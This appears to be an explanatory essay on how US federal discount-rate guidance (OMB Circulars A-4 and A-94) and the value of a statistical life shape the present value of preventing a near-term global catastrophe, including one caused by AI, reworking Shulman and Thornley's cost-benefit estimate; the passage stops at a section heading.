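# Discount rates in US regulatory guidance and the value of preventing a near-term AI catastrophe

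## Present value and the federal rules on discounting

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces a future benefit or cost to express it in today's terms. US federal agencies use discount rates when they evaluate regulations or programs with effects over many years, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them which rates to use. For regulations, OMB set rates of 3 and 7 percent in 2003, replaced them with 2 percent in 2023, and restored them in early 2025.

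Agencies mostly do this arithmetic for familiar hazards such as dirty air or unsafe cars, but it is the same for any hazard. Suppose a measure taken today prevents a catastrophe caused by AI that would otherwise happen in ten years, or in thirty. How much is that worth today under the federal rules, and how much does the answer depend on the discount rate?

The method is compound interest run backwards. At a rate r, a dollar invested today grows to (1+r)^t dollars after t years. A dollar that arrives in t years is therefore worth only this much now:

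1/(1+r)^t

This fraction is the discount factor, and multiplying a future amount by it gives the present value. A benefit of $1 million ten years from now has a present value of about $820,000 at 2 percent, $744,000 at 3 percent and $508,000 at 7 percent. If the same benefit arrives in thirty years, its present value falls to about $552,000, $412,000 and $131,000, respectively. The reduction compounds, so the choice of rate matters more the longer the wait. The present value at 2 percent is 1.6 times the value at 7 percent after ten years, and 4.2 times after thirty.

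A program's net present value is the sum of its discounted benefits minus the sum of its discounted costs. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) makes this the standard criterion for federal programs. A positive value counts in a program's favor and a negative one against it. Measures against a catastrophe usually cost money early and produce benefits late, if at all. A higher discount rate lowers their net present value because it shrinks the distant benefits and barely changes the early costs. OMB also wants analysts to discount every future effect, including those without a dollar figure. A death prevented in 2056 therefore counts for less than one prevented next year, whether the analyst reports lives or money.

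### Inflation and probability

Discounting is different from adjusting for inflation, though the two are easy to confuse. Banks and bond markets quote nominal interest rates, which include the inflation lenders expect. Real rates exclude it. In a memo on rates for calendar year 2026, OMB (2026) forecast that ten-year Treasury notes would yield 3.7 percent nominal and 1.6 percent real, which implies expected inflation of about 2.1 percent a year.

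Real and nominal rates both give the correct present value when applied to the right amounts. Real rates apply to constant dollars, which have the same purchasing power in every year, and nominal rates apply to the dollar amounts actually paid at the time. OMB forbids mixing the two. For example, $1 million in constant dollars, received ten years from now, has a present value of about $853,000 at the real rate of 1.6 percent. Discounting it at the nominal rate of 3.7 percent gives about $695,000, which is too low because the nominal rate adjusts for inflation that constant dollars already exclude. The 2, 3 and 7 percent rates in the federal guidance are all real.

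The probability, not the discount rate, accounts for the chance that the benefit never comes. If a measure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of securing the $1 million benefit in year ten, the expected benefit is $1,000, and its present value at 3 percent is $744. Someone who also raised the rate because the benefit is doubtful would count the same doubt twice. With the two kept separate, a person who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and one who thinks it is close to impossible can still agree on a discount rate and disagree only about the probability.

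### Who must follow the rules

Presidents of both parties have required benefit-cost analysis of major regulations for more than forty years. President Clinton signed the order now in force, *Executive Order 12866* (White House, 1993), to replace President Reagan's 1981 order. It requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of each "significant" rule, then send the assessment and the rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the office within OMB that reviews regulations (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

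A rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. It is also significant if it may materially harm jobs, competition or public safety, among other things, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues. A rule on advanced AI could plausibly meet several of these tests.

Under the order, an agency must make a reasoned judgment that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and must consider effects it cannot quantify. If a statute sets a different way of deciding, the statute prevails. The 1993 text exempts rules on military or foreign affairs functions, except those on procurement and on trade in non-defense goods. It also did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, which have traditionally operated at some distance from the White House. President Trump extended it to those agencies with another order in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's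 *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*.

OMB explains how to do the analysis in two documents. Circular A-4 covers regulations, and Circular A-94 covers federal programs and investments. An agency would use Circular A-4 for a rule requiring AI developers to test their models before release, and Circular A-94 for a budget request to fund research on AI safety.

The 1992 text of Circular A-94 applies throughout the executive branch to decisions whose measurable effects last three years or more. Agencies must follow it in the analyses they send to OMB to support budget requests and proposed legislation. The circular is only a suggestion for their internal planning, and a university that receives a federal grant need not follow it.

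Circular A-4 gets far more public attention than Circular A-94. When OMB proposed revising both in 2023, it received 4,492 comments on Circular A-4 and 50 on Circular A-94. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, suggests this is because regulations put costs directly on companies, which fight back, while the cost of federal spending is harder to see.

Agencies today follow Circular A-4 (2003) for regulations and report results at discount rates of 3 percent, based on returns on government debt, and 7 percent, based on returns on private investment. Circular A-94 (1992) sets a base-case rate of 7 percent for public investments and other programs that serve the general public. The much lower Treasury rates apply only to narrower decisions, such as whether to lease or buy a building.

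The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) brought back the first of these older texts, and OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought back the second. OMB's online list of memoranda showed no later change to either circular as of summer 2026.

Agencies do not always estimate both benefits and costs as the circulars require. The Regulatory Review notes that OMB's yearly reports to Congress suggest only about half of the major rules subject to this requirement include both estimates. When an estimate is missing, it is usually the one for benefits. The benefit of preventing a catastrophe is hard to measure, but there is an established method that starts from what people pay to avoid small risks.

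### From a lower probability to a present value

Agencies put a dollar figure on saving lives with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that together should prevent one death on average. For example, suppose a safety measure would lower each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 in a town of 10,000 people. If each resident would pay $700 for it, the town would pay $7 million in total and could expect one fewer death, so the VSL is $7 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life, since nobody knows who would have died.

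Researchers estimate the $700 either by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do, such as how much they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms or how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter that applies standard benefit-cost analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. European agencies rely more on surveys. The US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The health and environmental agencies each used roughly $12 million.

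To apply the method to catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Nothing in history meets that definition. It excludes an AI disaster that kills one billion people, and one in which people lose control of their future but stay alive. An event that kills 5 billion people counts whether the survivors rebuild within a century or die out.

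Suppose that a set of measures lowers the probability of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1,000. This figure is only illustrative. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion people would kill at least five in every nine. If Americans face the same risk as everybody else, the measures lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that reduction would prevent an expected 181,500 deaths.

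The analysis uses the expected number of lives saved, 181,500, which is an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the measures make no difference to whether a global catastrophe happens, and in the remaining case they save more than 180 million Americans.

At $7 million for each expected death prevented, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion if it comes immediately. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that it comes only at the end of the decade. The ten-year discount factor at 7 percent is 0.508, so the present value is $646 billion. At 3 percent, the other rate that agencies use for regulations, it is about $945 billion.

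Doubling either the reduction in probability or the VSL doubles the result, regardless of when the catastrophe would have occurred. The effect of the discount rate depends on that timing, because the rate enters the calculation through the exponent t.

The calculation includes only American lives, which fits the federal rules. In Circular A-94 (1992), OMB tells analysts to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and to report effects abroad separately. Counting all 9 billion people at the American VSL would multiply the total by about 27.

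The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from data on things like bike helmets and hazardous jobs, so it is fair to doubt whether it applies to a catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, point out that the VSL is a local measure, meaning that it gives the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of survival. People would presumably pay far more than that rate implies to escape a certain or very likely death. The VSL would therefore probably undervalue a policy that removed a large risk of catastrophe.

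The objection has less force in the example above, where each person's risk of death falls by only about 1 in 1,800. That is still more than five times the 1 in 10,000 reduction on which researchers often base their estimates. At a VSL of $7 million, it implies that each American would pay about $3,850, or about $15,400 for a family of four. The standard method assumes, perhaps correctly, that a family willing to pay $2,800 for the smaller reduction would pay five and a half times as much for the larger one.

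## How the 7 and 3 percent rates were set, 1972 to 2003

In the late 1960s, federal agencies discounted future costs and benefits at widely different rates, so a project that passed in one department could fail in another. The Bureau of the Budget, which became OMB in 1970, issued a circular on the subject in June 1969. OMB replaced it on March 27, 1972, with *Discount rates to be used in evaluating time-distributed costs and benefits*, an early version of Circular A-94. OMB's default real rate was 10 percent until 1992.

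The 10 percent rate came from the opportunity cost of capital, the return money would have earned in private investment. When the government taxes or borrows a dollar, or makes a company spend one, somebody may invest a dollar less. If that investment would have earned 10 percent a year, a public program that earns 6 percent leaves the country poorer than the investment would have.

Other federal offices disagreed. Around 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, set out a policy of discounting at the interest rate on Treasury debt. The Congressional Budget Office similarly assumed a real rate of 2 percent and tested its results at 0 and 4 percent. GAO pointed out that people might have consumed the money used for a program rather than invested it. On this view, a program that returns more than private investment is generally worthwhile, but one that returns less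 may be worthwhile too.

On October 29, 1992, OMB cut its default to 7 percent in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). OMB kept the principle behind the earlier rate but updated the estimate, writing that 7 percent was roughly the pretax return on an average private investment in recent years. The pretax return is the relevant one because the taxes on an investment are part of what society gets from it. If a $100 machine earns $7 a year and its owner pays $2 of that in tax, the owner keeps $5 and the public gets $2.

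OMB included a sample ten-year program in the circular. It costs $140 in total and yields $230, mostly in the second half of the decade. Its net present value is $36 at 7 percent, compared with $22 at the old rate of 10 percent and $62 at 3 percent. The 1992 change would have raised the present value of the measures described earlier, which prevent a global catastrophe at the end of a decade, from about $490 billion to $646 billion.

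OMB defined the 7 percent rate as a pretax return, but Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, describes both the 10 and the 7 percent rates as after-tax returns. He adds back taxes and inflation, gets market rates of about 18 and 14 percent, and finds them too high for this century. Adding only the 3 percent inflation that Cordes assumes to the 7 percent rate gives a market rate of about 10 percent, a much less surprising return for a business to earn.

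### The method OMB preferred in principle

Even in 1992, OMB preferred the shadow price of capital method to using a single rate. The shadow price is a multiplier that converts a dollar of displaced investment into the value of the consumption it would have produced. For example, a dollar of investment might have produced 7 cents of consumption a year forever. At a 3 percent discount rate, that consumption would be worth $2.33 today, so the analyst counts each displaced dollar as a cost of $2.33 and discounts all costs and benefits at 3 percent.

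The shadow price method raises the cost once, whereas a 7 percent rate shrinks the benefit a little more for each year it is delayed. If the whole cost displaces investment, the two methods agree for a benefit about 22 years away. The shadow price method is less favorable than the 7 percent rate to a benefit ten years away and more favorable to one thirty years away.

Few agencies could apply the method. GAO found that its results varied greatly across plausible assumptions about how much people save and reinvest. OMB required agencies to get its approval before using the method, and in 2003 OMB still considered it too undeveloped for routine work.

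OMB's Circular A-94 (1992) also calls for an additional calculation for public spending, with costs raised by 25 percent. Taxes distort what people buy and how much they work, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. In this calculation, a $1 billion AI safety research program would count as costing $1.25 billion.

### Adding a 3 percent rate

In February 2003, OIRA, then headed by John Graham, a risk analysis specialist from Harvard, published new draft guidance on regulations. The draft kept the 7 percent rate and added a second rate of 3 percent. OMB issued the final text, Circular A-4 (2003), that September, and OIRA answered critics of the guidance in *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003), a report to Congress.

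OMB first checked the older rate against new data. It divided each year's income from private capital, including the taxes on it, by the value of that capital, which included homes, land and inventories as well as factories and equipment. In 2001, for example, capital worth $30.2 trillion earned $2.04 trillion, or 6.7 percent. The return also averaged 6.7 percent from 1947 to 2001, ranging from 5.2 percent in the early 1980s to 8.3 percent in 1965. Corporate capital alone earned 9.1 percent.

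These are average returns on all existing capital. The opportunity cost of a new rule depends on the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar invested would earn. That may well be lower, since companies tend to take their best opportunities first and some of their profits come from a lack of competition. Such criticism helped persuade OMB to drop the 7 percent rate in 2023.

The 3 percent rate is an estimate of the social rate of time preference, the rate at which society trades consumption now for consumption later. OMB inferred this rate from the return on government bonds, because people who buy them give up spending today for a known return. Ten-year Treasury notes had yielded an average of 8.1 percent since 1973, while consumer prices had risen 5.0 percent a year. OMB rounded the 3.1 percent difference to 3.

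OMB attributed the gap between the two rates mainly to taxes, which leave savers with less than their investments earn. Risk also contributes to the gap, because private investments can fail and investors therefore demand a higher return from them than from Treasury securities.

In Circular A-4 (2003), OMB calls a 7 percent rate appropriate when a rule mainly displaces private investment, and a lower rate appropriate when it mainly reduces consumption, for instance by raising prices. Suppose a rule requires AI developers to run expensive safety tests. The 7 percent rate fits better if they pay for the tests by building fewer data centers, and the 3 percent rate fits better if they charge their customers more. An agency seldom knows in advance how a cost will be divided between investment and consumption, so OMB requires results at both rates.

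Agencies may also use a rate above 7 percent. OMB suggests doing so when a rule would draw money away from corporate investment in particular, where real returns were about 10 percent in the 1990s. An opponent of a rule on AI companies could reasonably ask for a calculation at 10 percent, which was the default rate in 1972.

Both rates had critics. Milton Weinstein, a Harvard health economist who reviewed the draft, thought 7 percent was too high even as an upper bound and recommended 2.5 to 3 percent. OMB replied that he seemed to be influenced by the recent slump in financial markets. An economist at the Environmental Protection Agency argued that 7 percent overstates society's return on private investment, because some of that investment causes pollution. OMB answered that he had not shown that the effect was large. Richard Belzer of Regulatory Checkbook, a group that examines agencies'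 analyses, wanted a single, weak default of 7 percent.

Twenty years later the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the 3 percent rate. Its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft* called basing the rate on government debt arbitrary, on the grounds that choosing a social discount rate is an ethical decision. The Institute is right that bond yields cannot settle the ethical question. The rate this method produces also depends on the period used, and for the thirty years before its 2023 draft, OMB got 1.7 percent.

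One commenter asked OMB to use higher rates for longer periods, as is common in bond markets. OMB declined because thirty-year interest rates had exceeded five-year rates by only about half a percentage point on average over the previous 25 years. Agencies therefore apply the same two rates whether a catastrophe is ten or thirty years away.

### Discounting lives

In its report to Congress, OMB gave three reasons for discounting lives at the same rates as money.

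OMB began with a choice between saving 10,000 lives within 15 years and saving 10,000 lives in 50 years. Without discounting, the two options are equally good, and OMB thought common sense favors the earlier one. Most people would probably agree, but that only supports using some positive rate. Common sense hardly requires a rate of 7 percent, at which a life saved in year 15 counts for almost 11 times as much as a life saved in year 50. At 3 percent, it counts for 2.8 times as much.

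OMB also relied on a paradox named after Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin, two analysts at the RAND Corporation. Suppose a program would save 10,000 lives for $10 million, or $1,000 per life, and an agency discounts the money but not the lives. If the agency postpones the program for ten years, the present value of the cost falls to $5.1 million at 7 percent, or $508 per life. Another ten years of delay would lower it to $258 per life. Waiting another year always reduces the cost per life, so the agency never starts the program.

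The last reason was opportunity cost. Money that could save a life now could earn interest instead. If it costs $1 million to save a life, an agency could save one person now or invest the money at 7 percent and save almost two people in ten years. This assumes that the cost of saving a life does not rise in the meantime, and that someone actually invests the money and later spends it on saving lives.

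Several commenters, including the Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling and groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, rejected the comparison with money. They accepted discounting for dollars but argued that losing a life is a different kind of loss, and that nobody can put a life in a bank. They worried especially about diseases that appear long after exposure. If a pollutant causes cancer thirty years later, discounting at 7 percent removes 87 percent of the value of preventing it.

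Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University who later headed OIRA, had taken a middle position in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* (1999). He accepted discounting when a person exposed to a hazard today may fall ill decades later, because that person may prefer to have the healthy years sooner. He rejected it for comparing people of different generations, because someone born in 2080 is not worse off for being born later, and no one is choosing between benefits at different times in their own life.

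Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell replied to such objections in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007). They argued that once an agency has used the VSL to turn a lower risk of death into dollars, it is discounting only dollars. They agreed that people today may owe more to later generations than benefit-cost analysis implies, but thought the government should meet that obligation directly. Refusing to discount might hurt later generations, who could lose the returns on better investments.

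This reply is good when an agency reports dollars but incomplete when it reports lives, because the case for discounting then depends on opportunity cost. The agency also has to discount the right dollar amount. People in thirty years will probably be richer and willing to pay more for safety, so the agency should use their value of a statistical life rather than today's. GAO had noted that if the value of a life grows about as fast as income, the effective discount rate on future lives can be close to zero. With growth of 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, for instance, the effective rate is about 1 percent.

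### Postponement when the danger is a catastrophe

The Keeler-Cretin paradox assumes that a program would save just as many people if it started later. This assumption is plausible for a vaccine against a common disease but wrong for a measure against a catastrophe that could happen while the agency waits, because later spending cannot save the people the catastrophe has already killed.

The measures in the earlier example prevent an expected 181,500 American deaths. If the danger is spread evenly over the next ten years and then ends, delaying the measures by a year means failing to prevent an expected 18,150 of those deaths, a loss of about $127 billion at $7 million each. The delay also lowers the present value of the cost by 6.5 percent at a discount rate of 7 percent. Even if the agency does not discount lives at all, waiting looks better only if the measures cost more than $1.9 trillion,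 and they would then fail the cost-benefit test anyway because their whole benefit is $1.27 trillion.

The paradox can return if the same danger is spread over a longer period, more than about 15 years at 7 percent or 34 years at 3 percent. An expensive but worthwhile measure could then look better after some delay, but not after indefinite delay, because each further year of delay saves less and the yearly danger does not shrink. The paradox is therefore a weak reason to discount the deaths from a near-term catastrophe.

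Opportunity cost is a better reason for discounting. The catastrophe will probably not happen, and if it doesn't, people can invest the money they didn't spend on prevention and use the proceeds to save other lives. If it does happen, the investment won't help the people who die. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a 7 percent return is worth only about 5.9 percent on average. OMB's historical figures don't include this correction, because no global catastrophe occurred between 1947 and 2001. The correction is small unless the yearly risk is high, so the argument for discounting still largely holds.

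### Effects on later generations

OMB was less certain about how to discount effects on future generations. In Circular A-4 (2003), it acknowledged that individuals may prefer to consume sooner themselves, but that society may have no right to apply that preference to people who cannot take part in the decision. Even someone who gives every generation equal weight might still discount, because later generations will probably be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. OMB cited estimates from the 1990s that put the appropriate rate for this approach at 1 to 3 percent. It also mentioned the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that uncertainty about future interest rates justifies lower discount rates for the distant future.

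OMB had two reasons for keeping the usual rates. First, using a lower rate could shift resources from people today to richer people later. That concern is weaker for a catastrophe, which would leave any survivors poorer. Second, OMB warned of time inconsistency, in which an analyst's verdict changes only because time has passed. If an agency discounts benefits to later generations at a lower rate, a rule with early costs and distant benefits can look better merely because the agency waits a year to analyze it. This argument closely resembles the Keeler-Cretin paradox, and neither accounts for what might happen during the year.

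The draft had allowed rates as low as 1 percent for rules with important effects on later generations. Karen Florini of the advocacy group Environmental Defense supported 1 percent. She opposed a rate of zero because it would give infinite value to any benefit that continues forever, whereas at 1 percent, $1 million a year forever is worth $100 million today. But she thought a rate above 1 percent would make distant benefits trivial. A benefit of $1 million in 200 years has a present value of about $137,000 at 1 percent, $2,700 at 3 percent and $1.33 at 7 percent. Several economists and business groups opposed a rate that low, and Belzer called it a transfer of wealth to people who would probably be better off.

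In the final text, OMB allowed agencies to add a sensitivity analysis at "a lower but positive discount rate," but still required them to report results at 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate matters mainly for losses that continue long after a catastrophe. It has little bearing on deaths in a catastrophe ten years from now, since most of the victims would already be alive today.

OMB also let agencies decide how many years to include, but advised them to look far enough ahead that adding more years would not change the result much. A higher rate requires fewer years. For a benefit that is the same every year forever, the years after the fiftieth provide 3 percent of the present value at a 7 percent rate, 23 percent at a 3 percent rate and 61 percent at a 1 percent rate.

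### Risk neutrality and switch points

In Circular A-4 (2003), OMB tells analysts that they should generally assume society is risk neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 181.5 million people is then worth the same as saving 181,500 people for certain. An agency may assume something else if it explains why.

GAO wrote that analysts might discount future benefits at a lower rate if a policy makes society's future less variable. This is plausible. Most people buy insurance, which costs them money on average, because it pays when they are badly off, and preventing a catastrophe is valuable in the same way. However, OMB's Circular A-94 (1992) says that changing the discount rate is generally the wrong way to adjust for a project's risks, and suggests adjusting the benefits and costs themselves where possible.

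For rules with an economic effect of $1 billion or more, OMB also requires a formal analysis of uncertainty, with probability distributions for benefits and costs. Agencies may use expert judgment where data are lacking, as they would have to for an AI catastrophe. OMB accepted that political pressure could distort such judgments and recommended peer review and consulting several experts.

Analysts can also look for switch points, the values at which a measure's net benefits change from positive to negative. The switch point for the discount rate is the break-even rate. Suppose the measures in the earlier example cost $800 billion today. Their benefit is worth $945 billion at 3 percent and $646 billion at 7 percent, so net benefits are positive at the lower rate and negative at the higher one. The break-even rate is about 4.7 percent. When plausible assumptions lead to opposite results, OMB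 tells the agency to investigate which assumption is more appropriate. Here the agency would have to find out whether the $800 billion would come mostly from investment or from consumption.

The agency can also calculate the break-even reduction in the probability of catastrophe. If the measures cost $800 billion, they break even by lowering that probability by 0.085 percentage points at a 3 percent discount rate, or 0.124 points at 7 percent. Experts whose estimates of the risk from AI differ tenfold would therefore disagree about these measures at either rate.

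## The 2023 calculation of catastrophe prevention at 7 percent

Shulman and Thornley posted their calculation online in early 2023 and later updated it. When they first posted it, 7 percent was the higher of the two discount rates in federal guidance on regulations. They concluded that the United States should spend $400 billion on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even at that rate. Two earlier writers had tried similar calculations for other dangers.

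### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that benefit-cost analysis could be applied even to the end of the world. One of his examples was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it, and eventually the whole planet, into more of the same. Posner put the loss at $600 trillion and the probability at 1 in 10 million for each of the ten years the collider would run, so the expected loss was $60 million a year. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, explains that Posner discounted these losses at 3 percent, for a total of about $500 million. Including them turned the collider's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

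The discount rate had little effect on this result. At 7 percent, the expected loss would still have been about $420 million. The value of a life mattered far more. Posner used $50,000, about a hundredth of the usual figure, because he thought people care disproportionately little about risks below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, and at $5 million a life the expected loss would have been about $50 billion. In *The Black Hole Case*, an article on lawsuits against a later collider, Johnson (2009) reversed Posner's result with much smaller changes. Raising the collider's yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life to $35,000 gave a net gain of $1.1 billion.

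Discounting mattered more in Posner's example of abrupt climate change, because he assumed that the damage would be permanent. He valued the loss of a fifth of US output at $67 trillion using a 3 percent rate, but at 7 percent it would be about $29 trillion. He also sketched alternatives to conventional discounting but, according to Parson, never used them.

Posner had a quick check that needs no discount rate. He divided a year's spending on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which the spending would be roughly right. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against bioterrorism, and he put the loss from the worst attack at $1 quadrillion, so the implied probability was 2 in a million. He thought the actual probability was much higher, so the country should do more. He didn't apply the method to superintelligent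 machines, which he thought were decades of scientific progress away.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact that would kill everyone. He argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because the benefit includes the value of all future human lives. This argument depends on a very low discount rate. At a 3 percent rate, the years after the first century would provide only about 5 percent of the total value if the same number of people lived in every year.

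Shulman and Thornley object to valuing a measure by its effect on all future generations and then comparing its cost with the thresholds governments use for ordinary programs, as Matheny's article does. A government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Their own calculation therefore leaves out everyone who would be born after the catastrophe.

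### The $400 billion package

Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package would go to preventing pandemics. The Biden administration had requested $88.2 billion over five years for this, and they double that amount to cover a decade. They add $18.4 billion to build a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens, and $10.4 billion a year to run it. Better enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention would cost another $80 million a year. They also allow up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war and up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

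As in the earlier example, Shulman and Thornley expect the package to lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1.27 trillion undiscounted and $646 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. The discounted benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost by $246 billion, a return of about $1.61 per dollar spent.

Several assumptions in the 2023 calculation count against the package. The calculation uses the higher federal discount rate and a low value of a statistical life, and it leaves out the benefits of preventing smaller disasters and saving lives abroad. It also assumes that the government pays the entire cost on the first day of the ten years and that the entire benefit comes on the last. If the benefit came evenly over the ten years, it would be worth about $892 billion at 7 percent, nearly as much as a benefit on the last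 day is worth at 3 percent.

### The same package at other rates

Only the discount rate changes between rows of the table. The present value at 7 percent comes from Shulman and Thornley's chapter. The other rows, the break-even values, and the separate results for AI below are all reruns of their calculation and do not appear in the chapter.

| Discount rate | Present value of benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost | Smallest cut in risk that pays (percentage points) |
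|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $1.04 trillion | $2.61 | 0.038 |
| 3 percent | $945 billion | $2.36 | 0.042 |
| 7 percent | $646 billion | $1.61 | 0.062 |
| 10 percent | $490 billion | $1.22 | 0.082 |

The package passes at every rate in the table, including the 10 percent that OMB required until 1992. Its break-even rate is about 12 percent, or about 15 percent if the cost is $319.6 billion rather than $400 billion.

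Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent raises the benefit by 61 percent, less than half the 136 percent by which it would rise if the value of a statistical life went from the bottom to the top of the Transportation Department's range.

The discount rate can still decide whether a more expensive measure is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of one that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They call it too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. They are right at discount rates of 7 and 3 percent. At 2 percent, however, the benefit is $1.04 trillion, so the United States should pay for the measure alone if it has to.

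The discount rate also matters more if lives are assigned a lower value. Health researchers often value a year of life in good health at $50,000, a figure that Shulman and Thornley consider arbitrary and out of date. If the value is raised to $100,000, which roughly corrects for inflation since the mid-1990s, they calculate that the package's benefit is $412 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. The package then barely passes, with a break-even rate of about 7.3 percent. At $50,000, the benefit would be $206 billion at 7 percent and about $301 billion at 3 percent, so the package as a whole would fail at both rates, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

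### Costs and benefits in the same years

The discount rate affects these ratios only because Shulman and Thornley put ten years between the cost and the benefit. In practice, a government would pay for most of the package year by year, and the country would get some protection each year.

Suppose that the government spends $40 billion a year for ten years, and that each year's spending prevents 18,150 expected deaths in the same year, worth about $127 billion. If d₁ is the discount factor for the first year, d₂ for the second and so on, the ratio of benefits to costs is:

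127 × (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d₁₀) / 40 × (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d₁₀) = 127/40 ≈ 3.2

The sum of the discount factors is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio is 3.2 at any discount rate, including 2 and 7 percent. The rate also cancels when spending varies from year to year, as long as each year's benefit is proportional to that year's spending.

Net present value depends on the discount rate because discounting shrinks each year's $87 billion surplus. Over the decade, the surplus is worth about $611 billion at 7 percent and $782 billion at 2 percent, and no discount rate can make it negative.

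Posner (2006) makes a related point in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* about moving people away from coasts where tsunamis may strike. He writes that the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the total. The same reasoning applies to his collider example, where the expected loss of $60 million a year offsets 24 percent of the $250 million yearly benefit at any discount rate. The rate matters only because the laboratory had to build the collider first.

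Costs and benefits will rarely occur at the same time. Safety research may take years to produce anything useful, and a surveillance network protects nobody until it is built. If benefits lag spending by a constant number of years, the benefit-cost ratio is 3.2 divided by (1+r) for each year of the lag, where r is the discount rate. A three-year lag lowers the ratio to about 2.6 at 7 percent and 3.0 at 2 percent. The package's costs would exceed its benefits only if the lag were longer than 17 years at 7 percent, or 58 years at 2 percent.

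How much the discount rate matters therefore depends on the delay between each expenditure and its benefit. Government research funded now against a danger expected in thirty years involves a long delay, while government inspections that are funded each year and lower the danger in that year involve almost none, even if the program runs for thirty years.

### The AI part of the package

Shulman and Thornley test the package as a whole, but AI accounts for at most $10 billion, or about 3 percent, of its itemized costs. If the government pays this amount at the start and the benefit comes after ten years, the AI measures must lower the probability of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 65,000, to break even at a 7 percent discount rate. The required reduction is 1 in 95,000 at 3 percent and 1 in 104,000 at 2 percent.

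Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1 percent for this decade. The AI measures would then be worth their cost at a 7 percent discount rate if they removed 1/680 of the risk. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, they would have to remove about 15 percent of it. If the risk this decade were below 1 in 65,000, the spending would not be justified at 7 percent even if it were certain to eliminate the risk.

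The last two people might change their minds about the probability, but a different discount rate is unlikely to change their minds about the spending. Switching from 7 to 2 percent lowers the required cut in risk by only 38 percent, and estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than that.

The $10 billion covers research and governance work, but not what companies and their customers would lose if the government delayed AI products. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of better goods and cures for diseases. To justify an immediate cost of $100 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, a rule would have to lower the risk by 0.015 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,500.

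### Higher estimates and people already alive

Shulman and Thornley consider 0.1 percentage points too cautious an estimate of what the package would achieve and think 0.5 is better. They say this raises the benefit-cost ratio to more than 5, though at 7 percent their inputs give about 8. They then raise the VSL from $7 million to the Transportation Department's main figure of $11.8 million and lower the discount rate from 7 percent to 3 percent. The benefit rises to about $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

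The change to the discount rate matters least of the three. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by less than 1.5. If the rate stayed at 7 percent, the ratio would still be almost 14.

They also ask how much of the benefit goes to people who are already alive, since some voters may not want to pay for anyone else. Using population projections and life expectancies, they calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were alive in 2025. That share of the $646 billion is about $517 billion, still well above the cost. Counting only this share lowers the break-even rate to a little under 10 percent.

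This is probably an underestimate. The VSL is a value per death, and children born after 2025 would make up a smaller share of the deaths than of the life-years, since they would have more years ahead of them than the average American in 2035. Either way, the package doesn't depend on concern for distant generations, because most of the people it would protect can vote now or will be able to soon.

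### The assumed cut in risk

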